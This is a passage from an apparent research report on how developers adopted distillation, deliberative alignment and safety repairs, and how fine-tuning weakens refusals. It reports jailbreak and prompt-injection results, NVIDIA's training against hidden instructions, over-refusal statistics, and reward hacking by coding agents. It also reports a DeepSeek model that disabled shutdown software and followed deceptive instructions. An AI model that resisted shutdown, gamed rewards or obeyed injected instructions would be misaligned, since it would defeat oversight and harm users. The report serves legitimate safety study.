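If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or about 0.7. If the specialist gives it only 0.03, the reward is about −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole answer. By default, Xiaomi adds a GRPO-style advantage to this reward so that the student also learns from whether its answer was right.

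Xiaomi's student model improved from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, its score rose from 42.5 to 45.4 but stayed well below the teacher's 51.7. The student's creative writing got worse.

| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | Months after Xiaomi | Version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March | 2 | One stage in a series of reinforcement learning stages |
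| DeepSeek, V4 | April | 3 | More than ten specialists, compared over the whole vocabulary |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 5 | More than ten specialists, two rounds and a warm-up |

If we count only the three best-known models, the lags are three months for DeepSeek and five for NVIDIA. But *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a closely related method, and counting it shortens NVIDIA's lag to two months.

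DeepSeek's three-month gap may not be an adoption lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits the method to two earlier works on distillation, not to Xiaomi. DeepSeek was also already close to the idea, having trained six specialists for its previous model, V3.2, in December 2025 and combined them by imitation and GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Yuxian Gu as the first author of one of the credited works, and a member of DeepSeek's research staff has the same name. If they are the same person, DeepSeek had hired someone with expertise in the method.

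Both companies changed the method and explained why. DeepSeek found that rewarding only the token the student had written made training noisy and unstable, so it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token. This took a lot of engineering because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and the teachers can have trillions of parameters. DeepSeek stored a compact internal result from each teacher and reconstructed the probabilities only when needed.

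NVIDIA's first attempts at merging gave poor results when the teachers and the student had learned from different examples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on data like the teachers' solved much of the problem. The student's score on GDPval, a test of office work, rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up and to only 35.3 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA thought the teacher's skill on this exam came from reasoning the student rarely produced on its own, which left the teacher little to correct.

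The method kept spreading. By November 2026, *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering tasks, had used it to merge four specialist models. Other developers, including Microsoft, did not use it. Lambert and Timbers describe how Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to imitate its specialist models' written answers.

### What general training staff could do

ByteDance's repair of GRPO is close to the kind of case that would count most against the alignment-staff prediction. The method was hard to reproduce from the published account, but ByteDance's team matched DeepSeek's result within about two months of R1's release by diagnosing faults in reinforcement learning, which is the work of general training staff. DeepSeek and NVIDIA applied the same kind of skill to distillation. DeepSeek's author list for V4 has about 270 people in research and engineering and no separate safety group, and *Branch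 and Consolidate* (2026) lists more than 550 authors in its citation of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

These firms may have had alignment staff. The Future of Life Institute's count does not cover Xiaomi, ByteDance or NVIDIA, and NVIDIA employs people who work on safety. DeepSeek's count of zero refers to publications rather than employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not documented whether they use GRPO, so there is no comparison group. A lab with many alignment researchers might have adopted it sooner or found its biases earlier. We can still conclude that a developer does not need a large published safety programme to adopt a difficult training method.

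This conclusion doesn't carry over to safety methods, chiefly because teams get much clearer feedback on mathematics than on safety. The DAPO team knew that its first run had failed because it scored 30 and DeepSeek had scored 47. Nobody has an equally trusted score for whether a model refuses the right requests, or one that would have exposed the stock reassurances of Anthropic's over-trained models. Developers also have a commercial reason to get group relative policy optimization working, since they all want a model that is better at coding.

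General training staff deal with some alignment problems when these interfere with their own work. NVIDIA worried that its coding agent would cheat by looking up the official fix for a bug, so it deleted the later history of each project and blocked downloads from GitHub. It also noticed that more capable models were better at exploiting the reward model for chat, so it built a larger reward model. Both problems would have undermined the results NVIDIA was training for, whereas dangerous advice written in fluent prose does not lower a model's coding or chat scores.

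NVIDIA also trained a specialist model purely for safety. It learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents such as résumés and support tickets. NVIDIA had one model keep rewriting these instructions until another obeyed them, and kept only the attacks that worked. A program then checked whether the specialist had taken the action the attacker wanted, which let NVIDIA train against these attacks with its usual methods. In October, NVIDIA gave its "alignment teacher" for chat 30 percent of the distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the largest share.

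Xiaomi trained a safety specialist too, but neither company's main table of distillation results includes a test of harmful requests or hidden instructions. NVIDIA's table does show a rise from 46.3 to 78.7 on a test of whether the model avoids making up answers when it doesn't know. Outsiders can see that both developers adopted the method, but not how much of the specialists' ability to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks remained after the merging.

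## Deliberative alignment and the outside repair of DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024. The technique mainly teaches a reasoning model which requests to refuse, so developers have much less to gain commercially from it than from group relative policy optimization. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and testers soon found it was easy to misuse. By April 2025, three university-led teams had retrained smaller versions of R1 to refuse harmful requests, one of them using only 1,000 examples.

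### How a model learns the rules

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, written rules help to produce the training labels, but the text of the rules is not part of what the model learns. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that such a model has to infer from a mass of examples where the limits lie, and then has to answer difficult requests without time to think. OpenAI's method teaches the model the rules themselves:

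1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it adds the rules for that category of request to the model's instructions. The model reasons in writing about how the rules apply, then answers.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results. OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model has to learn their content to reproduce it.
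5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers with the rules in view, and the model learns to reason about them more effectively.

People write the rules, but nobody has to write or label the answers. In OpenAI's published example, a user sends o1 a disguised request for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, the model works out what the user wants and recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law. It then gives a short refusal.

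OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, which OpenAI combined with jailbreaks. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than the other models at avoiding harmful answers and also more willing to answer harmless prompts. The method was already in a released model when OpenAI explained it. OpenAI (2024) had named it in o1's system card two weeks earlier.

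### What DeepSeek did to make R1 safe

The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1's safety training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to its guidelines, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to score R1's reasoning as well as its final answers. Unlike in deliberative alignment, the guidelines affected R1 only through this score.

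DeepSeek used the safety reward, and a similar one for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. It had found that longer training on such rewards led the model to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The smaller, distilled R1 models had even less safety training. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 but did no reinforcement learning afterward, so these models skipped the stage in which R1 was rewarded for safe answers.

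DeepSeek put much of its protection outside the model. On its own chat service, a list of keywords flags risky conversations. DeepSeek-V3 then checks each flagged conversation against eleven written standards, and the service can withdraw the answer. DeepSeek had two of the main ingredients of deliberative alignment, written rules and a model that could apply them, but it used them as a filter. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, but DeepSeek published the filter's instructions and advised other developers to build something similar.

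### What the tests found

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English covering 28 kinds of risk, then repeated the test with jailbreaks added. It used GPT-4o to judge the answers and reports that these judgments matched people's more than 95 percent of the time.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
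| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include the effects of any filters those companies use, so they can't be compared cleanly with results for R1's weights alone. V3 is a better comparison because both models were trained from the same pretrained model. Under jailbreaks R1 was more than twice as likely as V3 to answer unsafely, so the loss of safety must have come from post-training. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), also found some evidence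 that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

The table also supports OpenAI's claim that o1 gives fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, but o1 refused half of the questions, which DeepSeek suspected was due to a strict filter. These were all sensitive questions, for which DeepSeek preferred a careful answer to a refusal, so the figure doesn't mean that o1 refused half of all harmless requests. On XSTest, a public leaderboard that DeepSeek cites gave o1 97.0 and GPT-4o 97.3, which shows no improvement.

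Independent evaluators got very different results for R1, depending on how adversarial their prompts were. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that it answered safely 84.7 percent of the time on plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT. On 250 jailbreak prompts, it did so 62.8 percent of the time, about as often as Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ (64.0) and more often than an experimental Google reasoning model (53.2). Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts and R1 blocked none of them.

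The US government published the broadest comparison in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, a May 2025 update, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The announcement is openly political and quotes the Commerce Secretary on American dominance in AI, but the jailbreak result is close to the 85.9 percent that DeepSeek itself measured for the original R1.

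According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the government ran the weights itself for its tests, so DeepSeek's filter played no part. The American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which anyone can also download. If gpt-oss was part of the jailbreak test, the lack of a filter can't fully explain the gap.

### Three repairs

The first repair came within weeks of R1's release. Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Washington and two other American universities, had a distilled R1 model answer 50,000 prompts five times each. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated all five answers safe, and then chose one of those answers at random. This left 40,000 examples, which they used for supervised fine-tuning on four A100 chips.

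SafeChain taught models to reason safely but gave them no written rules. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) followed OpenAI's method much more closely. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, Google and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noted that nobody had published the policies or data that deliberative alignment needs. So they wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, drawing on the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. R1 answered about 41,000 harmful prompts with the relevant policy in view, and GPT-4o scored each result for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 results got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources.

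*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came from Tsinghua University, the company RealAI and two other Chinese universities. The researchers also began with deliberative alignment, but when they gave R1 detailed policies, its reasoning sometimes placed a harmful request in a more permissive category. They replaced the policies with a single instruction to look for clear risks and refuse if there were any. Removing answers without an explicit refusal left them with 15,000 examples.

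All three teams used only supervised fine-tuning and left out OpenAI's last stage, reinforcement learning. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Each team used its own tests, so the scores can't be compared across columns.

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
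| Rules in view when generating data | None | One policy per kind of harm | One instruction to refuse clear risks |
| Safety measure | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, average of four tests | Harm score from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT |
| Safety, before → after | 36.4% → 53.4% | 45.4% → 93.3% | 0.44 → 0.00 |
| Reasoning, before → after | Mathematics 68.1 → 65.5, coding 39.1 → 50.9 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 59.5 → 58.5 |

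(The reasoning scores for SafeChain and RealSafe-R1 are averages of the published results. The RealSafe-R1 average leaves out a truthfulness test that its authors included, which would have turned the small loss into a small gain.)

Across five models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training on STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by about one point. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all of SafeChain and ran their own tests, 70.6 percent of its answers were safe, compared with 93.3 percent after training on STAR-1. Careful selection and explicit rules evidently mattered more than the amount of data.

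It also mattered whether the examples contained reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on their prompts with GPT-3.5's safe answers, which contained no reasoning. The model then answered safely 95.2 percent of the time, but its score on a coding test fell from 39.3 to 14.5 percent. Training on SafeChain left that score unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that removing the reasoning from STAR-1 made reasoning models less safe, whereas ordinary chat models did better without it. A developer would therefore have had little use for deliberative alignment until it had a reasoning model.

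So few examples may have been enough because the models could already recognise many harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found cases where R1's reasoning described the risks of a request but its answer helped anyway. Jiang and colleagues found that when they made the 7-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning, 99.7 percent of its answers to StrongREJECT were safe. The training seems to have taught the models to act on what they had already learned, which is much easier than teaching them to recognise harm from scratch.

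Training an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight A5000 chips, or six chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours, on more powerful chips, for R1 and its experimental predecessor. Generating and scoring STAR-1's data cost extra, and the full R1 is too large to train on eight A5000s, but computing cost would not have been a serious obstacle for DeepSeek.

### Refusing harmless requests

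The outside teams had more trouble with the other half of OpenAI's claim. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in refusals of harmless prompts slight, but their own figures show that it was large, especially in the smaller models:

| Model size | Harmless XSTest prompts refused, before | After RealSafe-R1 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 6.8% | 35.6% |
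| 14 billion | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 4.8% | 18.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept its skill at mathematics but would have been useless for any question that sounded slightly dangerous, probably because all 15,000 training prompts were harmful and all the answers were refusals. The 32-billion-parameter model was more usable, but under one automated attack its harm score was still 0.27, down from 0.73.

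Wang and colleagues noticed the same problem in models trained on STAR-1, which also contained only harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite these prompts as harmless ones with a similar structure, and added 915 examples of R1 answering them. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that two models did not refuse rose from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, but the share of harmful prompts they answered safely fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent. More than half of SafeChain's prompts were harmless, which may have prevented the problem in its models, but Jiang and colleagues did not test for it.

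Within four months, these teams copied the easier half of deliberative alignment, teaching a model to refuse, with a few thousand examples at most. Teaching it to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous was harder, and a company with paying customers could not have shipped most of these models as they were. Experienced safety staff would probably have helped most with this second task, which may also depend on the reinforcement learning that all three teams left out.

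### Later open-weight models

DeepSeek could hardly have used deliberative alignment in the first R1, which came out a month after OpenAI described the method. R1-0528 is a fairer test because all three repairs were public by May 2025. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had also recommended in February that developers of R1 models try rule-based rewards and methods that use reasoning to improve safety. The government's 94 percent result shows that whatever DeepSeek had changed by May did not protect the downloaded model against a common attack.

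The evidence on DeepSeek's later models is thinner but more favourable. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found stronger safety controls in the company's latest model than in earlier ones. The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

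DeepSeek also paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the evaluation found the model safer than its predecessor but its protections still fragile, with a particular risk of misuse for cyberattacks. The US government's report on an earlier version of V4 Pro, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covers capability and cost but not safeguards, so it does not update the 94 percent figure.

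A model may have become safer because of deliberative alignment, a longer stage of ordinary safety rewards, or better data, and we can't tell which from test results. We should therefore record the method's use in DeepSeek's later models as unknown.

The same goes for Alibaba, although its reasoning models behaved differently from the start. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a 2024 preview of QwQ, which came too early to have borrowed from OpenAI's paper, answered 97.1 percent of StrongREJECT requests safely. Zhang and colleagues found that a later QwQ with 32 billion parameters refused only 2.8 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, but under attack it was about as harmful as the distilled R1 of the same size. By 2026 Xiaomi and NVIDIA were training separate specialist models for safety, so some open-weight developers had come to treat safety as a skill that needed its own training, whether or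 not they took the idea from OpenAI.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, and uses that attribution to make answers safer at inference time.

### Why a capable developer shipped without it

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for R1's weakness. DeepSeek had invented the training algorithm that others were copying, and R1 generated the reasoning that Wang, Zhang and their colleagues used in their repairs. DeepSeek's engineers could surely have fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples. They might have struggled to avoid excessive refusals, as the academics did, but they had far more data and computing power to work on the problem.

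A commercial motive is a better explanation. R1 attracted attention for its mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek limited the training on human preferences partly to protect those abilities. Misuse of the hosted chatbot could get the company into trouble directly, and there the filter cut unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9 to 4.3 percent, while refusing 87.3 percent of the prompts. The consequences of misusing downloaded weights fall mostly on others. The bad test results didn't drive users away either. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025.

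Regulation may also have given DeepSeek less reason to change the model's weights. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) bases its tests on a Chinese government standard called "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". If the authorities mainly look at services, a company can satisfy them by filtering its chatbot. DeepSeek's filter includes a standard on complying with local laws and policies. But Alibaba worked under the same rules, and its Qwen2.5 was much safer than R1 under jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test, so regulation can't account for the whole difference.

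Some of the apparent neglect was incomplete disclosure. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* called R1's weaknesses unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. It was written before DeepSeek's account of the 106,000 labelled prompts was available. DeepSeek's safety report uses leaderboard scores from that month, so the company must have completed it after releasing R1. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. Anyone who had classified DeepSeek in the spring as a developer that did no safety training would have been wrong, although the disclosure does not make the model any safer.

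The paper's list of contributions also names the people who led the work on code, mathematics, general tasks, data labelling and infrastructure, but credits no one with leading work on safety. Somebody at DeepSeek clearly did that work, perhaps as part of the general tasks. A safety team might have known no more about fine-tuning than these engineers, but it would have had a reason to object when R1 turned out to be much easier to misuse than V3.

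## Fine-tuners who inherit alignment from another developer's model

Many fine-tuners never run an alignment technique. They download a model that a larger developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, or they train their own model on text that such a model wrote. Either way, they can get a well-behaved model without any alignment staff. Keeping it well behaved is harder, because training on entirely harmless data can weaken its refusals, and the tests a fine-tuner normally runs may not reveal the change.

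### Copied weights and copied answers

Developers of open-weight models often release both a pretrained version and an "instruct" version, which has also gone through post-training. A fine-tuner who starts from the instruct version gets its refusals along with its other abilities. But developers rarely release their safety data, as *GR-SAP* (2026) points out, so the fine-tuner can't repeat the safety training if later work weakens those refusals.

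The other route is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. Zephyr's first training stage, for example, used dialogues written by GPT-3.5. If none of the prompts in the dataset are harmful, the student has no examples of the teacher refusing to learn from. *DART* (2026), a study of when models should treat demographic groups differently, found that the student learned to reason about the task but did not learn the teacher's restraint.

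Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruct models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic answers slightly more often (20.3 against 17.7 percent) and stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5 against 4.9 percent). But they protected private information much better, leaking it 49.7 percent of the time in one type of attack, compared with 96.5 percent for the instruct models.

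Distillation can also damage the student's existing alignment. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original model on every safety test. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students in several model families became more likely to comply with harmful requests after distillation on harmless tasks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. A teacher may also pass on hidden traits through data unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning, which *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) set out to measure.

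### From Llama 2 to current models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the responses. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses that received the worst possible rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. The researchers used Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2, so careless choice of settings does not explain its increase.

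Newer models have the same weakness, but its size varies widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) presented a software library for measuring and repairing such losses. They trained four instruct models for one epoch on harmless data from up to five fields, then averaged the models' refusal rates over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
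|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code removed most of the small Llama model's refusals but almost none of Qwen's, so a fine-tuner can't predict how many refusals a model will lose from the subject of the training data. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable.

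The training method matters too. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, LoRA might train a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, whose product is the correction. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

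*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by training for five epochs on samples of Alpaca. It measures how often the model complied with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set and tests its general knowledge with MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before → 100 → 5,000 |
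|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

The figures for full fine-tuning are alarming but not very typical. Those settings also badly damaged the Llama model's general knowledge, and a fine-tuner who ran any ordinary benchmark would probably have discarded the model. The Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it kept nearly all its knowledge and would have looked like a success, yet it complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

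### Evidence that the loss is smaller

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council got milder results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies had chosen their training settings arbitrarily. They trained four models with LoRA on five datasets, mostly tasks with checkable answers, and focused on the versions that did best at the task, since a practitioner would keep those. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts and used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge the responses.

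Safety usually got worse in the first epoch or two and then recovered. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses 5.1 percent of the time before training and between 3.6 and 7.8 percent afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen3 4B began at 27 percent and became safer on three of the four checkable tasks.

These results partly agree with those of Seth and colleagues, who also found little damage from fine-tuning on mathematics. They stopped training after one epoch, when safety tends to be at its worst, and they counted refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed that a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it, so a drop in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

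After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B answered many harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the measured rate of 48.7 percent overstates how often the model gave harmful responses.

All these researchers trained the models themselves, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. Eight models descended from Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruct version, or about 3 points lower without the pretrained model that they counted among the eight. Four descendants of Qwen3 1.7B were slightly safer than the original, but they refused harmless requests far more often, which lowered their score on that measure by 20 points.

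The audit may understate the loss because Han and Takahashi gave every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Even a model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below Meta's. The sample was also small and hand-picked. Still, a model's stated purpose did not reliably indicate its safety. One of the largest drops, 14 points, was in a model that its maker had trained on a content-safety dataset.

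Published medical models also vary. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that two medical models built on Qwen3 were less safe than the originals. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found that seven of the medical models committed fewer violations, no better than chance. Fine-tuning can destroy inherited safety but often doesn't, and nobody has a representative estimate of how often it does.

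### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One explanation is that safety training changes little in the model. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) cites earlier findings that alignment mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model begins with an apology, a refusal usually follows. Ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so fine-tuning on it teaches the model to begin by helping.

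Guo and colleagues looked inside a Llama model that had received extra refusal training before the harmless fine-tuning, to find what had changed. After the fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier than before and ended up stronger. Copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model apparently still had what it needed to recognise the request as harmful, but no longer acted on that information.

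Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples in the data cause the loss of safety. The ordinary Llama model complied with 52.7 percent of harmful requests after training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, by one measure, and with 76.2 percent after training on a random 100. Screening the data therefore helps but is not enough to keep the model safe.

### Protection that needs little expertise

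The simplest precaution is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, 19.7 percent of GPT-3.5's responses got the worst rating, compared with 31.8 percent without them. This undid less than half of the increase from 5.5 percent before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 worked no better. Guo and colleagues got much better results from a short round of safety training after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Their main checks for side effects were tests of knowledge and reading, which would not show whether the model now refused harmless requests.

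*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions, as happened in some of the outside repairs to R1. The choice of examples also matters, since *DataRx* (2026) reports very inconsistent protection from examples picked at random. General safety data may also miss the problem a particular fine-tuner creates. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained on answers suited to a research setting behaved badly in a setting where privacy mattered. Adding four times as much general safety data as task data did not reliably prevent this.

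Fine-tuners can also limit how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches generally did more damage, so lower learning rates and larger batches are a simple precaution. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA protected both models well after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but it did not protect the Llama model well after 5,000. SafeLoRA compares the pretrained and instruct versions of the original model to find the directions in which alignment moved the weights. Where the fine-tuner's weight update points too far away from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. It needs no extra data or training.

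Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, again choosing the most accurate version of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, SafeLoRA cut harmful responses from 6.9 to 3.2 percent and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On science questions, the same model was less accurate with SafeLoRA than without it (69.9 against 74.1 percent) and gave more harmful responses (6.7 against 3.6 percent). SafeLoRA is easy to run, but fine-tuners have to test the result to know whether it helped.

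Han and Takahashi propose a patch that strengthens the internal direction associated with safe behaviour. Someone could make it once for each original model and share it as a small file. On the Llama descendants, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points with little change in capability or unnecessary refusals, but the Qwen descendants showed sharper trade-offs. A shared patch would help fine-tuners with no safety staff, as TRL's implementation of DPO did.

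The last option is to leave the model unchanged and check requests and answers with a ready-made classifier such as Llama Guard, which fine-tuning the chatbot can't damage. DeepSeek's filter for R1 worked well, but DeepSeek used its own large model as the judge. There is less evidence for small open classifiers used with fine-tuned models. Seth and colleagues added a filter in a case study of a lending assistant but did not measure its effect separately. Classifiers also need to stay unmodified. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that fine-tuning open safety classifiers on Alpaca raised the overall success rate of attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 percent.

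### What fine-tuners report

No survey shows how many fine-tuners use any of these measures. The nearest evidence comes from model cards on Hugging Face.

| Source | Models examined | What the cards contain |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 derivatives of four small models | 147 (5.5%) document safety aims or measures |
| Han and Takahashi | 3,353 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B | 324 (9.7%) do so |
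| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) | About 98,000 models of all kinds | 9,555 (9.8%) have an entry for safety risks |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | 100 models of varied types | About 65% mention safety evaluation, often superficially |

The first two rows are the most relevant because they cover only fine-tuned models, but even their counts are too broad. Han and Takahashi had a language model read the cards and count any documented safety-related intent, including the intent to remove refusals. A card can also mention safety without reporting a test. But the counts surely miss some fine-tuners who test their models and don't write it down, and they exclude companies that keep their models private. The 65 percent in the last row comes from a small sample that was not limited to fine-tuned models.

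Documentation also gets thinner as people modify each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that model cards became shorter along chains of fine-tuning and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. Someone who downloads one of these may be unable to tell whether anyone has checked its refusals since the first developer did.

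### Noticing the loss

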